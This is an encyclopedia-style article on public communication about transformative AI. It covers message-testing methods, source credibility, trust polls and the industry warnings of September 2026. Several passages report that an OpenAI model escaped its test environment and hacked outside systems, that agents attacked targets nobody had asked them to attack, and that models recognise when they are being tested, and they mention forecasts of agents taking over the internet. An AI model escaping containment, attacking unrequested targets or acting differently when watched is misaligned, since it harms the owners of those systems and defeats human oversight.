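# Public communication about transformative AI: who should speak and what they should say

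## What is being asked and how the effects of a message are measured

Public communication about transformative AI means telling people outside the field what advanced artificial intelligence may do to society and what, if anything, they should do about it. Company heads, scientists, campaigners and officials all take part. They disagree about how large and how dangerous the changes will be, whom the public should trust, and which messages help. Researchers have studied similar problems for decades in communication about nuclear power, smoking, vaccines and climate change. A smaller, newer body of research tests messages about AI.

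### Transformative AI and why public belief about it matters

Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has used the term in roughly this sense since 2016, but its staff found that most newcomers misunderstood it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser partly blames loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history, which changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

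The definition specifies how large the change must be but not what it would consist of. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a comparison of rival definitions, notes that it is easy to give examples, such as systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs, but much harder to say what would count as those systems causing change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Two people can therefore hear the same sentence about transformative AI and picture quite different futures, so a poll on the subject may combine opinions about different things.

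In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that elected governments respond to public demand, especially on high-salience issues, which are those people rank high among everything they care about. On low-salience issues, officials and organised interests mostly settle the outcome among themselves. AI had low salience in June 2025, when respondents to a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that somebody has to mobilise the public. A reader who does not share their wish for stricter AI rules can reject that conclusion and still accept the link between salience and policy, which rests on political science unrelated to AI.

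The subject reached a mass audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In May leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England jointly warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. By 2025 the American government was emphasizing faster development in its AI Action Plan. The same year, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027*, a dated scenario of runaway progress, and the campaigners Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose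 title states its message. The Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked outside systems, gave campaigners a real event to cite. New warnings from the industry followed in September.

Research on public communication about transformative AI addresses three main questions. Does it matter who speaks if the words are the same? Do forecasts make people passive, especially when the forecaster gives a date or presents the outcome as certain? And do messages that name an action achieve more than messages that only describe a danger?

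### From supplying facts to studying decisions

Most of the theory comes from two neighbouring fields. One is risk communication, which deals with hazards. The Committee on Risk Perception and Communication's *Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report for the US National Research Council, defines it as an interactive exchange of information and opinion among individuals, groups and institutions. Many campaigners would dislike the committee's resulting standard for success, which is that the people involved understand the issue better and feel adequately informed, whether or not they agree with the speaker.

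*Communicating Science Effectively* (National Academies, 2017) defines science communication broadly, as the exchange of information and viewpoints about science to reach some goal. It distinguishes five goals: sharing the excitement of findings, building appreciation of science, informing a particular decision, influencing opinion and behaviour, and hearing from diverse groups. Influencing people is the contested goal. The report describes it as a goal for cases where the weight of evidence clearly shows that some choices have consequences for public health or safety, as with smoking. People dispute what the weight of evidence shows about AI, so a scientist who tries to persuade the public about extinction has less settled evidence to rely on than a doctor who campaigns against cigarettes.

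Both fields developed in reaction to what the National Academies call the deficit model, the idea that the public lacks facts and communication consists of experts supplying them. The model fails because the science is seldom settled, news usually reaches people through intermediaries they trust or distrust, and people who understand the facts may still act on other values.

Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, describes the history of risk communication as a series of strategies, each of which someone hoped would be enough. Technical experts began by getting their risk estimates right and saying nothing to the public, which looked suspicious once a hazard became news. So they released the numbers, which few people could use, and then explained them. Next they compared the new risk with risks that people already accepted. This tended to annoy audiences, who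 noticed that the comparison usually came from the technology's promoters. The experts then pointed to the benefits and learned to treat the public more respectfully, and eventually some of them invited the public in as partners. Fischhoff calls the account speculative because nobody had documented the history systematically, but he took part in it, and the mistakes he describes are easy to recognise.

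The deficit model gave way to asking what the audience already believes and what it has to decide. Fischhoff describes work by Jon Merz on carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck. Merz modeled the patient's choice and calculated how much learning about each possible side effect would affect it. Only a few of the many side effects made any practical difference, so those are the ones a doctor must explain. For people who want to understand a process more than they want a number, Fischhoff and colleagues developed the "mental models" approach. Researchers first use the science to diagram the factors that create and control a hazard. They then interview laypeople, partly with open questions, and map their beliefs onto the diagram. The resulting message fills the gaps and corrects the errors found in the interviews.

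The approach is harder to apply to AI. A surgical patient has a choice to make by a certain date, but someone who reads that AI may transform society within a few years often has no decision in mind. The communicator can't know which facts this reader needs without first working out what the reader could do.

How far these findings apply to AI is uncertain. The National Academies committee declined to assume that findings about other kinds of communication hold for science communication. The same caution is needed in extending findings about radon or vaccines to AI, where the worst outcomes have no precedent.

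### The ladder of outcomes

"Inform people about AI risk" is a poor goal because it specifies neither an audience nor a result, according to *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review for organisations that work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future). A message can change at least seven things, and studies reporting that a message "worked" often refer to different ones.

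| Outcome | What a researcher asks or counts |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Has the person heard of the matter at all? |
| Belief | What does the person think is true, or how likely? |
| Worry | How much does it trouble the person? |
| Policy support | Does the person favour a given rule? |
| Salience | Where does the person rank the issue among all others? |
| Stated intention | Does the person expect to sign, share, call or donate? |
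| Action | Does the person do it? |

These outcomes range from undemanding to demanding, but people do not reach them in that order. When the research firm Engagious tested scripts on American focus groups in 2026, respondents backed six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for a policy can also be high while its salience is low. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll in which 1,007 likely US voters chose between policies for advanced AI. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, but people who prefer them in a survey may not think about them when they vote.

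Climate research gives the clearest demonstration that a message can improve outcomes such as belief without changing what people do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured four outcomes. Making climate change feel close in place and time raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Evoking negative emotion raised willingness to share a climate fact on social media the most, by 12.1 percentage points. To measure action, the team gave participants a deliberately tedious task in which they searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they finished, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

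No intervention increased tree planting. The three that had done best on the other outcomes all appear to have reduced it.

The interventions that lowered tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five other interventions raised the number of trees, but this analysis was exploratory and some of the negative effects remained. Either way, the researchers could not have predicted the effects on tree planting from those on belief, policy support or sharing.

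### Four ways to test a message

The climate study is a survey experiment, the strongest design in common use. Researchers randomly assign people to see a message or to join a control group, which in this study read a passage from a literary text. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average answers estimates the effect of the message. The participants may still not be typical of the public. Vlasceanu and colleagues recruited about four fifths of theirs through online platforms, and belief in climate change already averaged 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. The setting is also artificial. Participants read what the researchers give them, usually without an opposing message, and often answer minutes later. The effect may fade within a week or disappear when people also see rival messages, and only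 a follow-up survey or a field trial would show whether it does.

In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer the same questions twice, and there is no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes one conducted at a Harvard event on March 11, 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case for extinction risk, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. After the event, 29 gave a higher estimate, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one.

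The headline rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates the change. Respondents picked from seven bands, so the median can only move from the midpoint of one band to the midpoint of another, and a few people near a boundary changing bands can be enough to move it. The mean, calculated from the band midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Something in that hour probably shifted those answers, since little else could have. But we cannot tell from this design whether it was the argument, being in a sympathetic crowd, or a wish to please the two speakers, who also ran the survey. We also cannot infer much about people who did not attend. This audience had chosen to attend a talk on human extinction, and its starting average was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Among the 15 attendees who knew only a little about the topic beforehand, nine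 (60%) moved up and nobody moved down, which is suggestive, but the sample is small.

In forced-choice tests, people compare messages instead of rating them. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes ranging from jobs to existential risk, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent answered fifteen questions, each time choosing the most and the least compelling of four randomly picked messages. This technique, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), is good at separating messages that would all score "fairly convincing" on an ordinary rating scale, and repeated choices from different sets show how large the differences are.

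But the scores only compare the eighteen messages with each other, so a high score doesn't mean that a message persuades people, and a low score doesn't mean that it fails to. Without a control group, the test cannot show that anyone changed their mind. It also measures what people find compelling, while the study's stated aim was to learn what would get them to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs, for example, scored best, yet people in the study's focus groups rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme.

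In a dial test, a small group listens to a speech or watches a video while each person turns a hand-held dial. Lawson, Fischer and colleagues (2020) describe the usual procedure in *Do touch that dial*. The group typically has about 25 people or fewer. Everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and rates only one quality, such as trust in the speaker. Software records the dial positions at a set interval, for example every second. Plotting the average against the script shows which sentences raised the ratings and which lowered them. A questionnaire at the end can't show this, because people forget what they felt two minutes earlier.

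The graph is less reliable than it looks. Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, points out that dial groups lack the sampling that allows a poll to represent a population. Order also affects the readings, and a passage that follows an unpopular one tends to score worse than it would alone. Mitchell retells a story from the researcher John Baggaley about a television producer who wanted to fire a presenter because the dial readings dropped whenever he appeared. Baggaley had to stop the firing, since low visual appeal did not make the presenter a bad teacher. Baggaley adds that a programme can score well from moment to moment and still fail at its main purpose.

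Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) shows both the uses and the limits of dial testing. The firm ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July, and held a second round in August. The discussions brought out reasons that dials can't record, such as one woman's question about who would regulate the regulators. In the first round, the script supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and conservatives were unconvinced. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident. The firm reports that this had a sizeable persuasive effect, though its summary gives neither dial scores nor the number of participants. Its explanation, that a real incident made the danger believable, is plausible, but the script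 also changed in other ways. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. A survey experiment could test the firm's explanation by giving randomly chosen groups two scripts that differ only in whether they use the warnings or the incident.

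## How the speaker changes what people believe

Few people can check a claim about what AI will be doing in five years, so most people judge the person who makes it. Psychologists use the term source credibility for how expert and trustworthy an audience considers a messenger. The messenger is whoever the audience thinks is speaking, even if someone else wrote the words. Because credibility depends on the audience, a physicist whom half the country considers a fraud has little credibility with that half, however much the physicist knows.

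### Expertise, trustworthiness and motive

A listener can consider a speaker expert but not trustworthy, or the reverse. The head of an AI company knows a lot about AI but has a financial interest in protecting the company's share price. A worried teacher has no financial interest in the subject, but also no special knowledge of what the next model will do.

Job titles are only one clue to expertise. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (*Current Research in Social Psychology*) found that good arguments changed people's attitudes partly by making the speaker seem more expert. This tended to happen more among people who rated their own expertise as low, which on AI probably includes most of the public. An unknown speaker can therefore gain some credibility by arguing well.

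The classic experiment on a speaker's reputation took place in a Yale history class. For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had students read four short articles, varying only the source named at the end of each. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students were told it came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

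The students gave their opinions five days before reading the articles, in what looked like an unrelated national survey, then immediately after reading, and again four weeks later. Sixty-one attended all three sessions, which gave 244 cases of one student reading one article. In the table, net change is the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the share in which a student moved away from it.

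| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net change of opinion, immediately | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change of opinion, after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Factual questions correct, immediately | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Factual questions correct, after four weeks | 64.5% | 66.7% |

The students learned about as much from the distrusted sources as from the trusted ones, but they accepted less of what they learned. Their judgments also depended on their earlier opinions. Students who already agreed with an article and saw a trusted name on it judged its conclusion justified in 72% of cases. For the same articles, the figure was 37% among students who did not already agree and saw a distrusted name.

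Within four weeks the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Forgetting explains why their effect shrank, but the effect of the distrusted sources had grown. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people remember a claim for longer than they connect it with whoever made it, so the reason for rejecting the claim fades first. Of the students who had not agreed with a distrusted source beforehand, 93% could name it right after reading and 55% a month later.

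These are small numbers, and the results differed across the four topics. On submarines, the net change was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. On cinemas, it was slightly larger for a film-gossip columnist, whom only 21% of the class trusted, than for *Fortune* magazine. The experiment also had no neutral source for comparison, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name helped an article or *Pravda*'s name hurt it. Hovland and Weiss suspected that most of the difference came from readers rejecting the distrusted sources.

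Hovland and Weiss also chose sources who could plausibly have argued either side. They expected no sleeper effect when people firmly associate a speaker with a position, because thinking about the issue would bring the speaker to mind again. That probably applies to the best-known campaigners and company heads in the AI debate, while an unnamed "industry expert" in a news report is much easier to forget.

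Hovland and Weiss varied a speaker's general reputation. Listeners also ask why a speaker is saying this to this audience. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment on this in 1978, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. Fast changes could put the company in financial trouble, while slow ones could permanently ruin a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech that always argued for protecting the river. The researchers varied whether the lawyer had earlier ties to industry or to environmental groups. They also varied whether the audience was made up of company workers or of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

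A lawyer with environmental ties who defended the river seemed sincere, but participants thought the lawyer would see only one side of the matter, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. If the lawyer defended the river in front of environmentalists, participants suspected a reporting bias, meaning that the lawyer was saying what the crowd wanted to hear, and they also doubted the lawyer's sincerity. In both cases the speech persuaded less than when the lawyer's background or audience suggested the opposite position. The lawyer who defended the river to company workers risked losing their votes, which is the experiment's nearest equivalent to a speaker arguing against their own interest.

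In Wood's account, listeners use what they know about the speaker and the setting to predict what the speaker will say. After the speech, they ask why the speaker took that position. If the speaker's background or the audience explains it, they have less reason to think the facts do, and they treat the message as biased. If the speaker goes against both, the facts remain the most plausible explanation, and listeners move towards the speaker's view.

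Sincerity does less to make a speaker persuasive than one might hope. A campaigner who has worried about AI for ten years may seem honest to everyone and still persuade few people, because listeners would have expected the same warning whatever the evidence showed.

The effect has limits. The researchers wrote the description of the town so that participants would start out neutral, and few people are neutral about human extinction. Wood reasoned that if a claim is far enough from what listeners believe, they may not consider that the speaker is making it because it is true. They may look for bias even in a speaker who has no reason to be biased. Earlier results were mixed. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker the participants knew nothing about.

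### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a speaker's motives could matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is seriously dangerous, and hears one person warn about it. The listener has some idea of how likely that person would be to give the warning if the danger were real and if it were not. The probabilities in this example are invented. The table includes the number of true and false warnings each speaker would give in 1,000 such cases, 100 of which involve a real danger.

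| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | True warnings | False warnings | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 0.95 | 0.80 | 95 | 720 | 12% |
| Company head | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60 | 360 | 14% |
| Insider who loses by warning | 0.50 | 0.05 | 50 | 45 | 53% |

The new estimate is the share of the speaker's warnings that are true. For the insider, that is 50 out of 95.

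The insider's warning moves the listener far more than the campaigner's, even though the insider misses half of the real dangers and the campaigner misses hardly any. The effect of a warning depends only on how much more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. The insider is 10 times as likely, the company head 1.5 times and the campaigner about 1.2 times. By the same arithmetic, if the campaigner examined the system and gave no warning, the listener's estimate of the probability of danger would drop from 10% to about 3%.

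Listeners have to guess these probabilities, and they can disagree about them even if they agree about everything else. Someone who thinks warnings of catastrophe are a way to advertise a powerful product will expect a company head to be just as likely to give one when there is no danger. The ratio is then 1, and the warning doesn't change that listener's beliefs. Each ratio also depends on both the speaker's honesty and the speaker's knowledge. An accountant at the company may risk as much by speaking out as an engineer does, but is more likely to be wrong about the model.

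The example has one speaker, but in practice people hear several. If a second insider independently gave the same warning, the listener's estimate would rise from 53% to about 92%. But if the two insiders were colleagues who left the same laboratory after reading the same memo, their warnings would not be independent, and the second would raise the estimate only a little.

Selection is a bigger problem, because reporters interview the people who speak up. Suppose a hundred insiders each have a 5% chance of warning when there is no danger, and each decides alone. Even with no danger, five will warn on average, and at least one almost certainly will. A listener who hears one warning, without knowing how many colleagues looked at the same system and kept quiet, learns very little from it.

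The example also treats a warning as a bare signal, like a fire alarm, although real speakers give reasons. The campaigner's warning alone shifts the listener's belief by about two percentage points, but the campaigner might also produce a document that would convince the listener no matter who supplied it. The example also assumes that the listener follows Bayes' rule exactly. Such a listener would not forget who the speaker was, but many of the Yale students had lost track of the speaker after four weeks.

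### Whom people say they trust on AI

Several organisations have asked Americans whom they trust on AI. The results depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and some of the organisations have a stake in the answer.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning group that published the 2023 pause letter. Asked which sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety, 69% named AI researchers or international bodies, and far fewer named AI companies or their leaders. The 69% combines university researchers, non-profit researchers and international bodies, so it does not show that 69% trust any one of them.

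In the full report from the polling firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), one respondent in five trusted nobody for such guidance, as did 35% of those who had never used AI. The firm also tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do, and those with low scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university and non-profit researchers. Respondents read descriptions of advanced AI that mentioned critics' warnings of extreme risks. If the trust question came after those descriptions, as it does in the report, the descriptions may have made the companies look worse.

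Americans are less likely to see AI scientists as trustworthy or competent than scientists in general. *Annenberg survey finds public perception of scientists’ credibility slips* (2024), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a national survey in which 28% of Americans agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, compared with 59% for scientists in general. For competence, the figures were 49% and 70%. Only 15% agreed that AI scientists share their values.

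The public doubts AI scientists' intentions more than their ability. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that people in 2025 rated AI scientists lower than scientists in general, by an average of 0.26 points on competence and 0.59 on trustworthiness on a five-point scale. AI scientists' overall ratings had not changed significantly since 2024, although many more people had used AI by 2025. Political division was also small, with liberals rating AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general.

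The Annenberg center has also asked how much people trust many groups "to act in the best interest of people like you", and the identical wording makes the groups easier to compare. In February 2024, 12% said they trusted AI scientists a lot or a great deal. In the same month, the figure was 41% for medical scientists, 16% for journalists and 5% for business leaders, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026).

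AI researchers led the Future of Life Institute's survey but did badly in the Annenberg center's, and differences in the questions may explain why. The institute asked people to choose from a list, so a group could come first merely because people trusted the others less. Annenberg asked about each group separately. The institute's description, "AI researchers at universities," leaves out company staff, whereas Annenberg's "AI scientists" may well bring to mind the people who build ChatGPT. A university researcher who talks to the public about AI should probably mention the university early.

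For the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more, that of an AI company's chief executive or that of their own member of Congress. Their member of Congress was chosen by 34% and the chief executive by 26%, while 40% were not sure. The network, a forum for government and industry, released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

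Its press release makes the gap in trust between scientists and company chief executives look larger than the figures justify. It reports that 54% trust independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, while the 13% it reports for chief executives includes only people who trust them "a lot". The release doesn't say how many trust chief executives "some", but 34% trust them "not at all".

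Among the 18% of respondents who use AI several times a day, the result reversed, with 44% choosing the chief executive and 34% the member of Congress. This group had only about 270 people, so chance could account for part of the lead. Still, Bryson Gillette similarly found that frequent users, technology workers and people who called themselves AI experts were more open to company involvement than other respondents. People who like AI may already trust the companies that make it, or using AI may lead people to trust them. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

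For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Their funding came from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, its alumni research foundation, the Morgridge Institute and the John Templeton Foundation. They grouped people by how much authority they grant to science, a measure that combines trust in scientific knowledge with willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions. Among those who grant science the most authority, 75% supported AI research and 37% expected large benefits for society, compared with 50% and 18% among those who grant it the least.

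The two groups hardly differed on danger, with 48% and 53% respectively rating it as high. So the people most willing to listen to a scientist are not especially worried about AI, and they are more hopeful about it than other people are. They may not expect a scientist to warn them about AI, though Eom and colleagues did not test how they would react to such a warning.

People's views on policy also vary with whom they trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, a 2025 analysis of American survey data, found that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation, while those who trusted industry were less likely to support it. These are correlations, so people who already want regulation may come to trust the regulator for that reason.

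### When different speakers say the same thing

Polls measure how much people say they trust a speaker. To learn whether the speaker changes what people believe, researchers have to present the same message under different names, as Hovland and Weiss did. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) did this with 2,142 Americans and a message about AI and energy.

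One message described how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and the other warned that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country. For each message, some participants read that the information came from scientific research and others that it came from a news article. A control group read nothing. Everyone rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The favourable message raised the rating by 20.4 points when attributed to research and by 20.7 when attributed to a news article. The warning lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively.

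The content therefore had a large effect, while the source had almost none. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge over an ordinary one. With that many comparisons, a single difference could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Hafner, Elmes and Read, which varied the knowledge and trustworthiness of people recommending heating systems and found that only the framing of the message mattered.

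The two sources in this experiment were too alike to show that the speaker never matters. The news articles reported scientists' findings, so a reader who trusted scientists had grounds to believe both versions. Neither source had an obvious motive to mislead, and neither lost anything by speaking. In the Yale experiment, by contrast, nearly the whole class trusted one source and almost nobody trusted the other. Comparing a company head with an employee who resigned would come closer to the disputes about transformative AI. The subject also differs, since energy use is less alarming than loss of control.

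Even so, there are good reasons to expect stated trust and measured persuasion to differ. A person answering a poll often has only a job title to go on, while a person reading a message also has its facts and arguments. Chaiken (1980) studied the simple rules people use when they don't work through an argument in detail, such as assuming that experts are usually right. Wood adds that people rely on these rules more when the subject does not involve them much and nothing depends on their opinion. Brodeur and colleagues paid their participants to read a short text and checked that they had understood it. Someone who half hears a warning on the radio may pay more attention to who is speaking, so the experiment may understate the messenger's influence in daily life.

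Polls and experiments also measure different kinds of trust. People may not want a company head to make decisions about AI (the subject of the Washington AI Network's question) but still believe that person's warning, because they did not expect a company to criticise its own product. A poll about general trust measures neither of the two probabilities that the listener needs in the worked example.

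The audience's existing opinion can even reverse the advantage of a credible speaker. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) reports two experiments in which a highly credible speaker could be more persuasive than a less credible one, less persuasive, or no different, depending partly on what listeners already thought. One explanation is that when a less credible speaker makes their case, people who already agree think of their own arguments for it, which strengthens their opinion. A famous scientist may therefore be most useful in front of doubters and add little in front of supporters.

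## Company heads and departing insiders as speakers

Company heads have both inside knowledge and a financial interest, so when one warns of catastrophe, listeners may take it as an admission, an advertisement for a very powerful product, or a request for rules that would suit the company. The wording can be the same in each case, so listeners have to guess the motive. The motive is easier to guess when an employee resigns to give the warning, because that person has much of the same knowledge and gives up at least a salary.

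In September 2026, a departing employee and the heads of three AI companies warned the American public within five days of each other. President Donald Trump and the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use to train and run their models, soon contradicted them.

### The warnings and the replies

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most computationally demanding phase of building a model. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

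In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". An insider is in a good position to know what colleagues believe. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. He himself predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

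Coxon first appealed to people inside the industry. He urged researchers to "call for different conditions", and said that preventing a global race might take costly measures such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". By September 13 he was on television, appealing to governments too. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he wanted international rules and hoped that China and the United States would slow down together.

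Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. Fortune (2026) counts it as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023, but earlier warnings had made less of an impression. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. This time, a senior colleague who was staying at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Business Today reports that Hubinger also put the probability that misaligned AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%.

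Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12. He had thought this made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because a group of AI agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

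Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly misaligned as those, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Business Today reported his warning as being that AI agents could take over the internet within six months. It left out his conditions about the agents' misalignment and capability, as well as the 12-month end of his range.

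Amodei asked every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and he wanted governments to require it of the others. He also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. He asked democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. His plan did not require anyone to stop training models.

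Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to give evaluators the same access, writing "we will do the same", according to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*. In an interview with *Fortune*, he called it unacceptable to take "a 10% chance of killing everybody" by the end of the decade. That remark gives a level of risk he would reject, but not his own estimate of the risk. He also said that the leading companies might soon announce an agreement to slow down, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Elon Musk, whose companies also build advanced models, wrote "Dario is right" but made no forecast or request of his own.

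Trump answered on September 13 at his golf resort in Ireland. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins" and blaming the warnings on "negative forces", which he did not identify. He agreed that "we can put guardrails", but said that these people were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He described a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and ended with a threat to traitors and leakers, which employees thinking of following Coxon had reason to believe applied to them.

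On September 14 Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the call on speakerphone. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump called the danger of AI a "hoax", while a Business Today headline applies the word to the backlash against data centres. He may have meant both, since his post that day had linked the two.

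In July, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), and asked Washington to stop letting science fiction influence policy. In September he praised Coxon's courage but said the panic created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He wanted the laboratories to handle the problem themselves. He said they can pause their work without waiting for a government if they lose control of it, according to Tiền Phong's Vietnamese report *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*.

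### What insiders know and what they give up

The best reason to listen to company heads is that they have seen things the public has not. Even an opponent, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, granted this when he wrote to Altman and Amodei, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

People inside an AI company have special knowledge only of present facts. Amodei can say with authority that Anthropic's own models have caused incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face, though less severe. When he estimates what agents will be able to do in 6 to 12 months, he is extrapolating, and people outside the company can do that too. Huang made roughly this distinction when he separated speaking up about problems inside a company from predicting the future, though his own claim that there will be no catastrophe is also a prediction.

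Coxon's evidence was also narrower than the reaction to it suggested. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. His first-hand evidence was that models now recognise when researchers are testing them and that his colleagues were afraid. His colleagues' fear is hard for outsiders to learn about in any other way, and Hubinger's reply supported his account of it.

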